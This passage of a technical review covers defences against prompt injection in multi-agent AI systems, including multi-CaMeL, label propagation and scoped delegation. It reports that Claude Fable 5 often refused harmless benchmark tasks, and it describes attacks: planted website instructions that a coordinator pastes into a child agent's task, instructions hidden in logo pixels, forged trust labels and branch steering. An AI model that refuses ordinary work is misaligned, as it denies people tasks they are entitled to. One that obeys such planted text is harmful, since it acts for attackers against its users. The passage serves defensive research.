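The child's interpreter fetches the summary only when this program runs. Julie may still see the planted text, but the text can't add a step to the program.

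The researchers instruct the parent's planning model to put anything derived from a tool's result into `variables`. They don't rely on the model to comply. The interpreter enforces two rules:

- A `message` must not depend on the output of any tool.
- A value in `variables` keeps its tags when it passes to the child.

The first rule covers all tool outputs, including those from trusted tools. If the coordinator looks up today's date, it can't write the date into an instruction, even though no attacker could have changed it. It must instead pass the date as a variable, and the child's planning model must write a program that works for any date. The rule is simple to enforce, but it withholds some harmless information that would help the child plan.

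In Biba's terms, the `message` is a high-integrity object, and the first rule applies his writing rule to it, so a line of the program that has used a tool's output may not write to the `message`. Everything else goes through `variables` with its label unchanged, so c(o) = p(o).

The first rule alone gives the whole system control-flow integrity. The coordinator's program depends only on trusted information, and so does every `message` in it. A child's planning model reads the `message` and the descriptions of its own tools, so the child's program also depends only on trusted information. The same reasoning applies at every level below. Replacing each call to a child with the child's own program then gives one plan for the whole system. The earlier proof no longer works because the instruction in a call to a child can't depend on an earlier result, though the call itself still can.

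Each child agent returns its answer to its parent as a tool result. The coordinator's interpreter stores the database agent's answer in a variable, and the coordinator can pass it to another child only through `variables`. This also prevents planted text from returning to the database agent as an instruction.

The second rule lets policies work across agents. Suppose only the user and Julie may read the applicants' information. The summary reaches the notification agent with that list of readers attached. When the agent's program calls the Slack tool, its own interpreter runs the usual CaMeL check, which allows a message to Julie and blocks one to anyone else. The system needs no central monitor as long as every agent applies the policies and no value loses its tags as it passes down or back up the chain.

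Multi-CaMeL extends CaMeL's interpreter, so it inherits the skipped-branch problem that Garby and colleagues found. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that a `message` could therefore depend on a tool's output without the interpreter detecting it. Multi-CaMeL doesn't retry failed programs, so it avoids the leak through CaMeL's retry loop.

### MultiAgentDojo

To test the designs, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo into MultiAgentDojo. They divided the tools in each simulated workplace among two to four specialised agents and put a coordinator above them. In the bank, for example, one agent makes payments, another reads files and a third changes account details. To pay a bill described in a file, the system has to move information from the file agent to the payments agent. Without CaMeL, dividing the tools changed no model's completion rate by more than about five percentage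 points.

The researchers paired each of the 97 user tasks with every attack goal for its workplace, which gave 949 attacked tasks for each model and design. They compared agents without CaMeL, agents that ran CaMeL individually, and multi-CaMeL. In every system, the same model did both the planning and the quarantined work for all the agents.

| Attack success rate (%) | No CaMeL | Individual CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
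|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Every attack that succeeded against individual CaMeL used boundary laundering. In one task, the user asks the system to visit Dora's and Eve's websites and send each of them feedback. The sites contain an attacker's instruction to send a link to another colleague. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the coordinator pasted the whole text of Dora's page into its instruction to the Slack agent. The Slack agent's program began by sending the attacker's link.

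Multi-CaMeL blocked a different planted instruction in the same task, and Peters-Gill and colleagues count the task as completed. But the coordinator's planning model couldn't see the websites and wrote the feedback in advance. It praised the clean design and informative content of Dora's site, whose only genuine text was a sentence saying whose site it was and another giving her email address. The planning model could have had the quarantined model write the feedback after reading the page. Because it didn't, the feedback was worthless, though the system was no less secure.

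The same run also shows that control-flow integrity doesn't stop an attacker from changing the data agents act on. The coordinator extracted Dora's email address from her website and passed it as a variable to the Slack agent, which invited that address to the company's workspace. Anyone able to edit the page could have substituted their own address. The researchers ran all the tests without policies, so nothing would have stopped the invitation. A policy requiring a trusted address could have stopped it, because multi-CaMeL would have kept the address's untrusted label.

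### What the protection costs

The researchers also measured how many tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking. Besides MultiAgentDojo, they used AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which a coordinator directs four specialised agents and a language model grades the answers. They excluded 29 of its 141 tasks because the data needed to complete them didn't exist.

In one of the remaining tasks, the user asks which sensors on a cooling machine might reveal an overheating compressor. The coordinator gets a list of sensors from one agent and passes it as a variable to another, which matches sensors to faults. Multi-CaMeL suits such tasks because the coordinator can instruct the second agent without knowing what is on the list.

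| Tasks completed (%) | MultiAgentDojo: no CaMeL | Individual | Multi | AssetOpsBench: no CaMeL | Individual | Multi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 | 75.9 | 55.4 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 64.3 | 20.5 | 26.8 |

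Fable 5's scores on MultiAgentDojo are low partly because it often refused harmless tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the simulated workplaces with attacks. On the 45 tasks with no refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

Most of the loss in task completion comes from CaMeL itself. On AssetOpsBench, individual CaMeL lowers completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowers it by a further 3.2. Most failures in both benchmarks happen because CaMeL's programs are fixed, so no step can be added when a result calls for one. In several AssetOpsBench runs, a child agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar. The parent's program was already written, so it continued with the wrong data.

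Peters-Gill and colleagues call the additional drop in task completion under multi-CaMeL modest. That is fair for Fable 5, which lost one percentage point on MultiAgentDojo and gained one on AssetOpsBench. It is much less fair for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lost more than a third of the MultiAgentDojo tasks they could still complete under individual CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, as the researchers note, the 95% confidence intervals for the two versions overlap for every model. But intervals can overlap when there is a real difference, and GPT-4.1's 16-point drop there is larger than chance would usually produce.

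### Nine attacks

The gap between 0.2% and 0.0% represents nine attacks, five against GPT-4.1 and four against Gemini 2.5 Pro, out of 4,745 attempts against each design. If the two designs were equally safe and the nine successes were independent, all nine would fall on the same side only about

2 × (½)⁹ ≈ 0.4%

of the time. The difference is therefore probably real, although some of the nine may come from the same user task and so not be independent.

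With GPT-4.1, multi-CaMeL stopped five more attacks than individual CaMeL but completed 13 fewer of the 97 tasks. With GPT-5.5, no attack succeeded even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding from these figures alone that individual CaMeL is the better choice, or that neither version is worth using with GPT-5.5, because stronger attacks that adapt to the target might do better. They cite a large public competition in which attackers had some success against every frontier model tested.

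The benchmark probably gives a poor estimate of how dangerous boundary laundering is. Its attacks come from AgentDojo and were written for single agents. An attack on individual CaMeL succeeds only if the coordinator puts the planted text into an instruction and the child's planning model then obeys it. It is unclear from these tests how often the coordinator did so. When it did, CaMeL no longer protected the child, and the result depended on the model's own resistance, which was weak in GPT-4.1. An attacker who knew how the system worked could look for requests that make the coordinator do this, and the non-composition result implies that such requests exist in almost any useful system.

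Zero successes in 949 attempts can't prove that multi-CaMeL is safe either. The 95% confidence interval for each model extends to about 0.4%, which is close to the attack success rate measured for individual CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case for multi-CaMeL rests on its first rule. If the interpreter enforces that rule correctly, planted text can't reach a child's planning model, however skilfully an attacker words it. Individual CaMeL doesn't provide that assurance between agents, even when its measured rate is low.

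### Branch steering

Under multi-CaMeL, untrusted data can still determine which planned steps the agents take. Foerster and colleagues named this branch steering. Suppose the user says, "If the supplier's email confirms delivery, have the payments agent pay the invoice I approved. Otherwise, have the mail agent send a reminder." The coordinator's program contains both calls, and whoever writes the email decides which one runs.

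The payments agent then receives an instruction that came entirely from the user's request. The instruction is labeled trusted and contains no sign that a stranger's email triggered the payment. A policy in the payments agent that requires a trusted amount and account would allow the call. Control-flow integrity also permits the call, because both branches were in the plan. The noninterference property that Garby and colleagues prove for their own language would forbid it, because changing the email changes what the agents do.

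A child's program can branch too, so the choices multiply down the tree, and some branches are easy to overlook. In the sensor task, the coordinator's program would repeat its request to the second agent, leaving out the list of sensors, if the agent's answer began with an error marker. Anyone who could influence the beginning of that answer could trigger the second request. That request would be harmless, but a fallback that spends money or deletes data would be riskier.

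*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested branch steering on agents that operate a screen, in areas such as bank transfers and warehouse logistics. The attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent and 89.5% of the time against one that separated the planning model from a quarantined model. These rates are weak evidence about MultiAgentDojo, because such agents' plans have far more branches than those in AgentDojo and the researchers designed the benchmark around this weakness. But they show that a fixed plan alone offers almost no protection when the plan already contains a branch that achieves the attacker's goal.

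Their remedy, COBRA, fixes limits for each branch before any untrusted data arrives. The planning model states which sites and tools a branch may use and what values it may send. During planning, the system asks the user for any critical value the task needs that neither the user nor an authorised source has supplied. Ordinary code then checks every outgoing request against the current branch's limits. COBRA stopped all the attacks and kept 97% of the two-model agent's ordinary performance. The benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action breaks the current limits, so the absence of successful attacks mainly confirms that the code enforces those limits. An attacker can still choose between branches whose limits allow the action, and the user has to be willing to accept any of those branches.

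Multi-CaMeL could prevent some branch steering by treating the choice of a branch as a dependency, as CaMeL's strict mode does. A `message` inside a branch that depends on a tool's result would then count as derived from that result, and the interpreter would reject it. But the coordinator could never assign a child a task that depended on what another agent had found, even when the user had asked for that.

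## What else must hold for authority never to rise along a chain?

Multi-CaMeL keeps an untrusted value's label when a parent agent passes the value to a child. The label records who may have influenced the value, but what the child can do with it depends on the child's tools. If a payments agent and a calendar agent receive the same request with the same label, only the payments agent can move money. Whether authority rises along a chain therefore depends on both the label of each request and the receiving agent's powers.

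*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) separates the two problems in a similar way. Even a complete cure for prompt injection would leave open which agent may read which data on whose behalf. Settling those permissions would not stop an attacker's text from misleading an agent that holds them. The paper is a position paper by an employee of an AI company, but it describes a case from a production system in which authority rose without any attack. A gateway was supposed to tie each user's session to one workspace. When that step failed, the gateway silently fell back to a login that wasn't limited to any workspace, and later requests reached data outside the user's intended limits. Integrity labels would not have helped, because nobody had planted any text. The engineers fixed the fault by making the request fail when the session could not be tied to a workspace.

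### From labels to authority

The link between labels and authority follows from the definitions in earlier sections, but this deduction is not a published theorem.

Number the agents along a chain 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let ℓₖ be the label of the request that agent k acts on, counting its arguments, and let P(ℓ) be the set of tool calls that the policy permits at label ℓ. Suppose that labels never rise from one agent to the next,

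ℓₖ₊₁ ≤ ℓₖ,

and that a lower label never permits more,

if ℓ ≤ m, then P(ℓ) ⊆ P(m).

It follows that

P(ℓₖ₊₁) ⊆ P(ℓₖ).

If all the agents share one policy, it permits each agent no more than the agent before.

Either assumption can fail. Boundary laundering breaks the first, because the label rises when the child receives the text. A policy breaks the second if it gives an agent an extra power when its data is less trusted. For example, a rule might let an agent delete mail without asking, but only if the mail is untrusted. An attacker could then give the agent that power by sending it a message.

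Even when both assumptions hold, they don't usefully limit a trusted request, since P(trusted) may include every call in the company. A user with few permissions can write a trusted request that reaches an agent with many. Security researchers call it the confused deputy problem when a program uses its own permissions for someone who lacks them. Biba's invocation rule guarded against this because a subject's level also determined what the subject could write, but the integrity label on an agent's request doesn't record anyone's permissions.

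The chain therefore has to carry the caller's limits as well. Let the grant gₖ be the set of calls that agent k may bring about, either with its own tools or by asking another agent. The first grant contains only what the user may do, and each later grant must lie within the one before:

gₖ₊₁ ⊆ gₖ.

The authority of the request at agent k is then

aₖ = gₖ ∩ P(ℓₖ).

Neither set can gain members along the chain, so aₖ₊₁ ⊆ aₖ. Agent k itself can run only the calls in aₖ that it has tools for.

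The grant has to be separate from the caller's list of tools. A coordinator often has no tools except its child agents. If the software limited each child to calls that the coordinator could make directly, the children couldn't do anything.

### A chain of three hops

Suppose Dana, a junior buyer, tells her company's assistant to pay a supplier's March invoice and to replace the supplier's bank account number with one she types in. She is allowed to read mail, send mail and pay invoices, but not to change bank details. The assistant passes her request to a purchasing agent, which passes it to an accounts agent and then on to a supplier-records agent. The shared policy permits all four calls in the table for a trusted request, but only `read_mail` for an untrusted one.

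| Agent | Calls its tools can make | Trusted request, label check only | Trusted request, label and grant | Purchasing agent has read the supplier's email, label and grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | none | none | none | none |
| Purchasing (hop 1) | `read_mail`, `send_mail` | `read_mail`, `send_mail` | `read_mail`, `send_mail` | `read_mail` |
| Accounts (hop 2) | `pay_invoice` | `pay_invoice` | `pay_invoice` | none |
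| Supplier records (hop 3) | `change_account` | `change_account` | none | none |

If the system checks only the label, the supplier-records agent changes the account. Dana wrote the whole request, so it stays trusted through all three hops, even though she was never given the power to change the account. Checking the grant as well prevents this without affecting the payment.

In the last column, the purchasing agent reads an email from the supplier before it writes to the accounts agent. This makes its context and everything it then writes untrusted, so the accounts agent can't pay the invoice, even though Dana is allowed to. The payment could go ahead if the purchasing agent kept the email in a variable and passed it on separately from the instruction, as multi-CaMeL requires.

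### Channels without labels

Labels can keep falling along a chain only if every message between agents carries one. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which the dangerous text first appears partway along the chain. The attacker hides an instruction in the logo of an email signature, for example in the lowest bits of the pixel colours or in the file's metadata, so a scanner that looks for suspicious text finds none. Later, an agent uses a tool to decode the image and passes the instruction to other agents as an ordinary result.

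Their defence, decode-time provenance binding, runs in the software layer between the agents and their tools. When a registered decoding tool returns text, the layer labels the text untrusted, signs the record and gives the agent only a reference to it. The layer keeps a ledger of what each result was derived from and which untrusted results have entered each agent's context. Before a critical call, such as exporting passwords, it checks the ledger and blocks the call if it finds that the arguments derive from an untrusted source or that the context contains one. The defence applies the low-water-mark rule and keeps the records where the agents can't edit them.

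In one test, agent A decoded a hidden instruction and passed it to agent B, which had a separate context. When the message went through the layer, the taint went with it and the layer blocked B's critical call. The defence doesn't cover B if A rewords the instruction and sends it by a route the layer doesn't control. Yocam and colleagues assume the layer handles all communication between agents, so such a route is outside their model. That is a strong assumption in a company where agents can also write to shared documents and chat channels. The researchers suggest tainting everything an agent writes once its context is tainted, as the basic FIDES planner does, but the label would still be lost if the other route couldn't carry it.

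The researchers tried 24 hidden instructions. All of them worked against an undefended system, 15 got past a keyword scanner and none got past the layer. Simple taint tracking without signatures also stopped all 24 within a single system. As with FIDES, stopping every attack mainly shows that the code works, and the tests used only one logo and one very small model. The layer also blocked one of three legitimate tasks, a payment that used an invoice number read from an image, until someone endorsed that number.

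A more serious weakness is how the layer assigns its first labels. It marks a tool's result trusted unless the tool is on its list of decoders or one of the tool's inputs is already untrusted. When the attack used a decoder that wasn't on the list, the layer signed the output as trusted and the attack succeeded. By the same rule, the layer would mark the text of an ordinary email trusted unless someone had registered the tool that reads mail.

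### Labels from another organisation

Within one company, a single layer can keep the ledger for every agent. An agent that receives work from another company has only the labels that arrive with the message. Any program that relays the message could change a label from "untrusted" to "trusted", so the receiver needs a way to authenticate the labels.

Yocam and colleagues tested what signatures and the ledger each contribute by removing them one at a time.

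| Configuration | Forged trusted label from another domain | Genuine trusted label for an irrelevant value, same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Full defence | blocked | blocked |
| No signatures | gets through | blocked |
| No ledger | blocked | gets through |

In the attack in the last column, a compromised agent reads a harmless configuration file and receives a trusted label for its contents. It then passes those contents as the argument of a call that the hidden instruction prompted. The label is validly signed and correct for that value. Only the ledger records that the decoded instruction had entered the agent's context.

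This attack would probably succeed between companies, because the receiver can check the signature but doesn't have the sender's ledger. The researchers tested it only within one domain. To prevent the attack, the sender's software would have to sign a label for the request as a whole, including the context in which the agent decided to send it.

The kind of signature matters too. The tests used a code computed with a secret key, which anyone able to check can also forge. Yocam and colleagues allow either a shared key or a public-key signature when tools run on several machines. Two companies that don't fully trust each other should choose the public-key signature, because the receiver can check it but not forge it.

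A valid signature identifies who issued a label but doesn't guarantee that the label is correct, as in the case of the decoder missing from the list. The organisations may also disagree about what "trusted" means. A company might reasonably label its contractors' notes trusted because it takes instructions from those contractors, but its customers have no reason to take instructions from them.

The definitions suggest a way to handle this. Let p be the label that company A signed, translated into company B's scale, and let t be the highest label that B is willing to give anything from A. B should then use

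c = p ⊓ t.

This keeps c ≤ p, which the previous section required for labels to carry over between agents. It also limits the harm if A labels its data carelessly or dishonestly, because no signature from A can raise a message above t. When labels are sets of possible writers, B can do the same by adding A to the set.

### Rules for clearing a label

Endorsement deliberately raises a label, so a chain also needs control over who may endorse. *SafeFlow* applies this control to workflows in which several agents each carry out part of a harmful task, and each part can look harmless when checked alone. For example, one agent might read a file of login settings, a second might rewrite what it found, and a third might email a password token to an outsider.

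Most of SafeFlow's labels describe what is at risk, such as access to credentials or sending data outside, instead of who wrote the data. But they spread like taint, with ordinary code copying them along every message and delegation between agents. The system holds back irreversible actions until it has assembled the whole workflow. It then releases an action only if the assigned task requires it and its target is authorised.

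The defence cut the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7% on four benchmarks, which include harmful requests from users as well as prompt injections. Agents completed 90.6% of the harmless tasks with the defence, compared with about 95% without it. When only three of the seven labels passed between agents and the checks on individual actions stayed the same, attacks succeeded 22.8% of the time. This is good evidence that labels need to pass along the whole chain.

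But 12.7% is well above the zero that a strict label check usually achieves. *SafeFlow* uses a language model to assign the first labels and later reconstruct the context of each step, and the code applies its rules to those records. If the model overlooks a credential, or the log lacks a link between two agents' actions, the code misses the forbidden path. Attacks designed to hide or split up this evidence succeeded 22.7% of the time.

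The release rule has the same weakness. When the researchers planted false claims of authorisation in retrieved text, attack success rose from 12.7% to 15.4%. The increase is small, but it suggests that planted text could influence the decision to release an action, which the earlier condition on endorsement forbids.

### Subagents that keep some tools

Willison's quarantined model has no tools. A system that tracks labels can be less strict. After an agent reads a stranger's message, it can still make any calls that its lowered label permits. *Language-Based Agent Control* takes this approach in a system called Elba.

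In Elba, models write programs in Haskell, a language in which a program's type limits the outside actions it may take. Software checks the type before the program runs. A program can start a subagent, which writes its own program, and that program must pass the same check. The parent can give the subagent a stricter type, such as one that permits no outside actions, but not a looser one. The type check therefore enforces gₖ₊₁ ⊆ gₖ.

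Elba tracks integrity with an existing Haskell library called LIO, which keeps a current label for the running computation and lowers its integrity whenever the program reads less trusted data. A parent can run a subagent in a separate computation, so if the subagent reads a stranger's Slack message, only the subagent's label falls. The subagent can draft a reply and return it as a sealed value, which the parent passes to the messaging tool without reading. If the subagent tries to send a message itself, the library checks the subagent's lowered label. If the parent has already read untrusted text, a subagent starts with the parent's lowered label, so the parent can't raise the text's integrity by passing it on as an instruction.

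The models tested resisted all of AgentDojo's ordinary Slack attacks even without policies, so the researchers simulated the worst case to test the policies. Whenever a subagent received text with a planted instruction, they replaced its entire prompt with that text, so the subagent treated the attacker's words as its task. They ran each of 21 user tasks against each of 5 attacks seven times, for 735 runs per model without policies and 735 with them.

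| Model | Attacks stopped, no policies | Attacks stopped, policies on | Tasks completed, no policies | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

AgentDojo's scoring code flagged 29 runs as successful attacks because the agent opened a particular web address. The researchers reviewed all 29 by hand and found no security violations.

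This is better evidence for the policies than most AgentDojo results, because the models' own resistance contributed much less. It still covers only the harm the policies define, and a compromised subagent could return a misleading draft without breaking any of them. The policies also prevented many legitimate tasks. With no attack, Elba completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks, depending on the model, while CaMeL completed 4 to 6 with its own policies on. Elba took about three times as long, because it queries a model again as new data arrives.

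The researchers prove that any property Haskell's type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents. This is true only if the generated code passes the check before it runs and the surrounding software is also written in Haskell. The guarantee therefore ends where a chain passes work to an agent outside Elba, such as one run by another company.

### What scoped delegation adds

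Other systems enforce the grant without tracking integrity. Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, describes one for government agencies, whose agents often pass work to contractors and other departments. An agent that wants to delegate must request a token from a central service, which is ordinary software and not a language model. The token lists the receiving agent's scope σ, meaning the actions it may take, and the service signs it only if

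σₖ₊₁ ⊆ σₖ.

Agents can't sign tokens themselves, so no agent can pass on more authority than it received. Each token contains a fingerprint of the previous token, which lets an auditor trace any action back to the person who started the chain. When work passes to another organisation, the service adds that organisation's required controls and keeps all the earlier ones.

In Patil's example, a citizen asks for a disability benefit claim to be processed. The first agent is allowed to read records and check eligibility. It delegates only the reading of records to a second agent, which then tries to send data to an outside address. A proxy blocks the call because the second agent's scope doesn't cover it. The second agent then makes a permitted query but returns a demographic profile of the applicant. Another check blocks this output because the agent is allowed to return only records, summaries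 and counts.

The subset check would also stop Dana's chain from changing the supplier's bank details, but it would not stop a prompt injection that asks for something within her scope. Suppose the supplier's email tells the agents to pay a second, fraudulent invoice. Dana is allowed to pay invoices and has delegated that power to the accounts agent, so the call is in scope. A label check would block the payment because the instruction came from a context that contained the email.

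Patil acknowledges that checking calls against a scope can't catch the malicious use of a permitted call, and that the output check can't evaluate the content of a permitted type of output. SentinelAgent also checks intent by using a small language model to compare each delegated task with the original request, but this check caught only 13% of malicious tasks that Patil had reworded to evade it.

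On a benchmark of 516 scenarios, the full system caught all 150 attacks and raised no false alarms on the 366 harmless cases. Patil designed both the benchmark and the defence, and says that he built each attack category so that one of the checks could catch it. The checks on calls and outputs caught all 150 attacks without the intent check, so the benchmark contained no attack like the fraudulent invoice, which would keep to permitted calls and outputs.

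A narrower scope reduces the damage such an attack can do. If Dana's token permits only paying the March invoice to the account already on file, the attacker's email can at worst trigger that payment. A scope that precise is hard to write because someone, or some model, has to write it before the agents know what the task will require.

### Changes during a run

A label or grant can be correct when an agent passes on a request and wrong a minute later. Suppose agent A delegates to B, B delegates to C, and monitoring software then reports that an attacker has taken over A. C still has valid credentials, and its request still carries the label assigned before the report.

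Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, deal with this by separating what an agent was given from what it may use now. If Dᵢ is the authority delegated to agent i and Eᵢ(t) is the authority it may exercise at time t, then

Eᵢ(t) ⊆ Dᵢ

must hold throughout. Before each protected call, the software checks the reported condition of the relevant agents on the path that led to the call. It can then restrict C because of what happened to A, even though nobody has revoked C's credentials. The check also works in the other direction, so if C reads a malicious document, the software reassesses the work that B and A were doing on the same task. Other branches of the workflow carry on. If a required status report is missing or out of date, the software refuses the call by default.

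This is a formal model with worked examples, and it relies on other software to detect the compromise. The model also makes the content of a label more important. If A turns out to be compromised, everything A influenced needs a lower label. Software can find that data if the labels list the possible writers, but not if they contain only the word "trusted".

Until the new information reaches every agent, some calls will go ahead that shouldn't. Many systems limit this by giving credentials an expiry time, but agents can do a lot in a short time. An agent that makes 10 calls a second with a credential valid for 60 seconds could make

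10 × 60 = 600

calls after the compromise. Tallam cites a 2026 analysis by Parakhin which favours a limit on the number of uses. If the agent has to renew its permission after every 20 calls, it can make at most 20 before the next check, however fast it works. Some of those calls may send money or delete files, and lowering a label afterwards doesn't undo them.
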